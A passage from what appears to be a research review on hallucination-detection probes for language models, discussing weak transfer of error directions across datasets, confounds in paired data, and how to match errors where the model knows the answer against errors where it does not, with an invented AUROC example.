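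Results across datasets suggest that no single direction fits all errors. The vectors δ from different datasets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.12. For comparison, the similarity was 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers, when it was split by category. In the simplified model of transfer used earlier, a cosine of 0.12 would lower the average AUROC of a probe that measures only δ from 0.834 to about 0.55.

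Lee and colleagues take the low similarity as a sign that the datasets contain different types of hallucination. However, the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and a method of writing wrong answers, while the other datasets contain dialogues built in different ways. Lee and colleagues did not sort the examples by what the models knew, so their comparison can't show whether the low similarity comes from the kind of error or from how each dataset was made.

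In a small test, they also applied the direction to 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B wrote itself. The AUROC was 0.477, within the range expected by chance, while a probe trained and tested on pairs reached 0.943 for the same model. The made-up answers that Simhi and colleagues used caused a smaller drop in performance.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) also warn about paired data in *PARALLAX*. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers, a score based only on the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. One of their probes fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. The size of this drop is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 0.64 for the same probe on the original HaluEval data.

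### Matching the two kinds of error

A fair comparison of HK+ and HK- errors would have to control for subject popularity, question difficulty, prompt wording and authorship. HK+ errors probably concern more popular subjects, because models tend to know more about those. HK+ questions are also easier for the model by definition. Prompt wording differs if one set comes from misleading prompts, and authorship differs if one set comes from another model.

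Response length can matter because a probe applied at the end of a long response may be far from the answer. For the chat version of Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.85 at the last token of the answer but only 0.71 at the last token of the whole response. If the model adds more explanation after one kind of error, a probe at the end of the response may do worse on that kind for this reason alone.

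Matching means comparing errors with correct answers that are alike in such respects. Here is an invented example for popularity. Suppose that 80% of HK- errors, 30% of HK+ errors and 20% of correct answers concern obscure subjects, and the rest concern famous ones. Three detectors all score every obscure subject above every famous one. They differ in how well they rank answers about equally popular subjects. The AUROC on all pairs of an error and a correct answer is

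P(obscure error, famous correct answer) + r × P(equally popular)

where r is the AUROC among equally popular subjects. For HK- errors, the first probability is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the second is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. With r = 0.7, the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.32 = 0.86.

| What the detector uses | HK-, all pairs | HK+, all pairs | HK-, matched | HK+, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity only | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
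| Popularity and a signal shared by both kinds | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Popularity and a signal found only in HK- errors | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Without matching, all three detectors seem to transfer poorly from HK- to HK+ errors. After matching, only the detector that uses a signal specific to HK- errors still does. The detector that uses only popularity never detected either kind of error, and the one that uses a signal shared by both kinds detects them equally well.

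Matching can leave a small test set, because obscure HK+ errors may be rare. Matching on broad groups such as "famous" and "obscure" leaves differences within each group. Researchers also shouldn't match on every variable. If ignorance itself makes a model less confident, matching on confidence would remove part of the difference that the test is meant to measure.

For HK+ errors, a researcher can even use the same questions for errors and correct answers, by pairing a question that the model gets wrong under prompt A and right under prompt B with another that shows the opposite pattern. Across the four answers, each question and each prompt appears once with an error and once with a correct answer, so neither the question nor the prompt alone predicts the label. Simhi and colleagues found many questions that a model gets wrong under only one of two prompts, so it should be possible to build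 such sets.

HK- errors don't allow this, because the model never answers those questions correctly. The correct answers for comparison have to come from other questions, which are easier for the model even if the subjects are equally popular. Any probe trained on HK- errors could therefore be detecting difficulty. Training on the balanced HK+ set and testing on HK- errors would avoid this problem, because difficulty would not help the probe during training. If the probe still scored well, it would have learned something that both kinds of error share. That could be the model's low confidence in its answer, which a comparison with the output probabilities would have to rule out.
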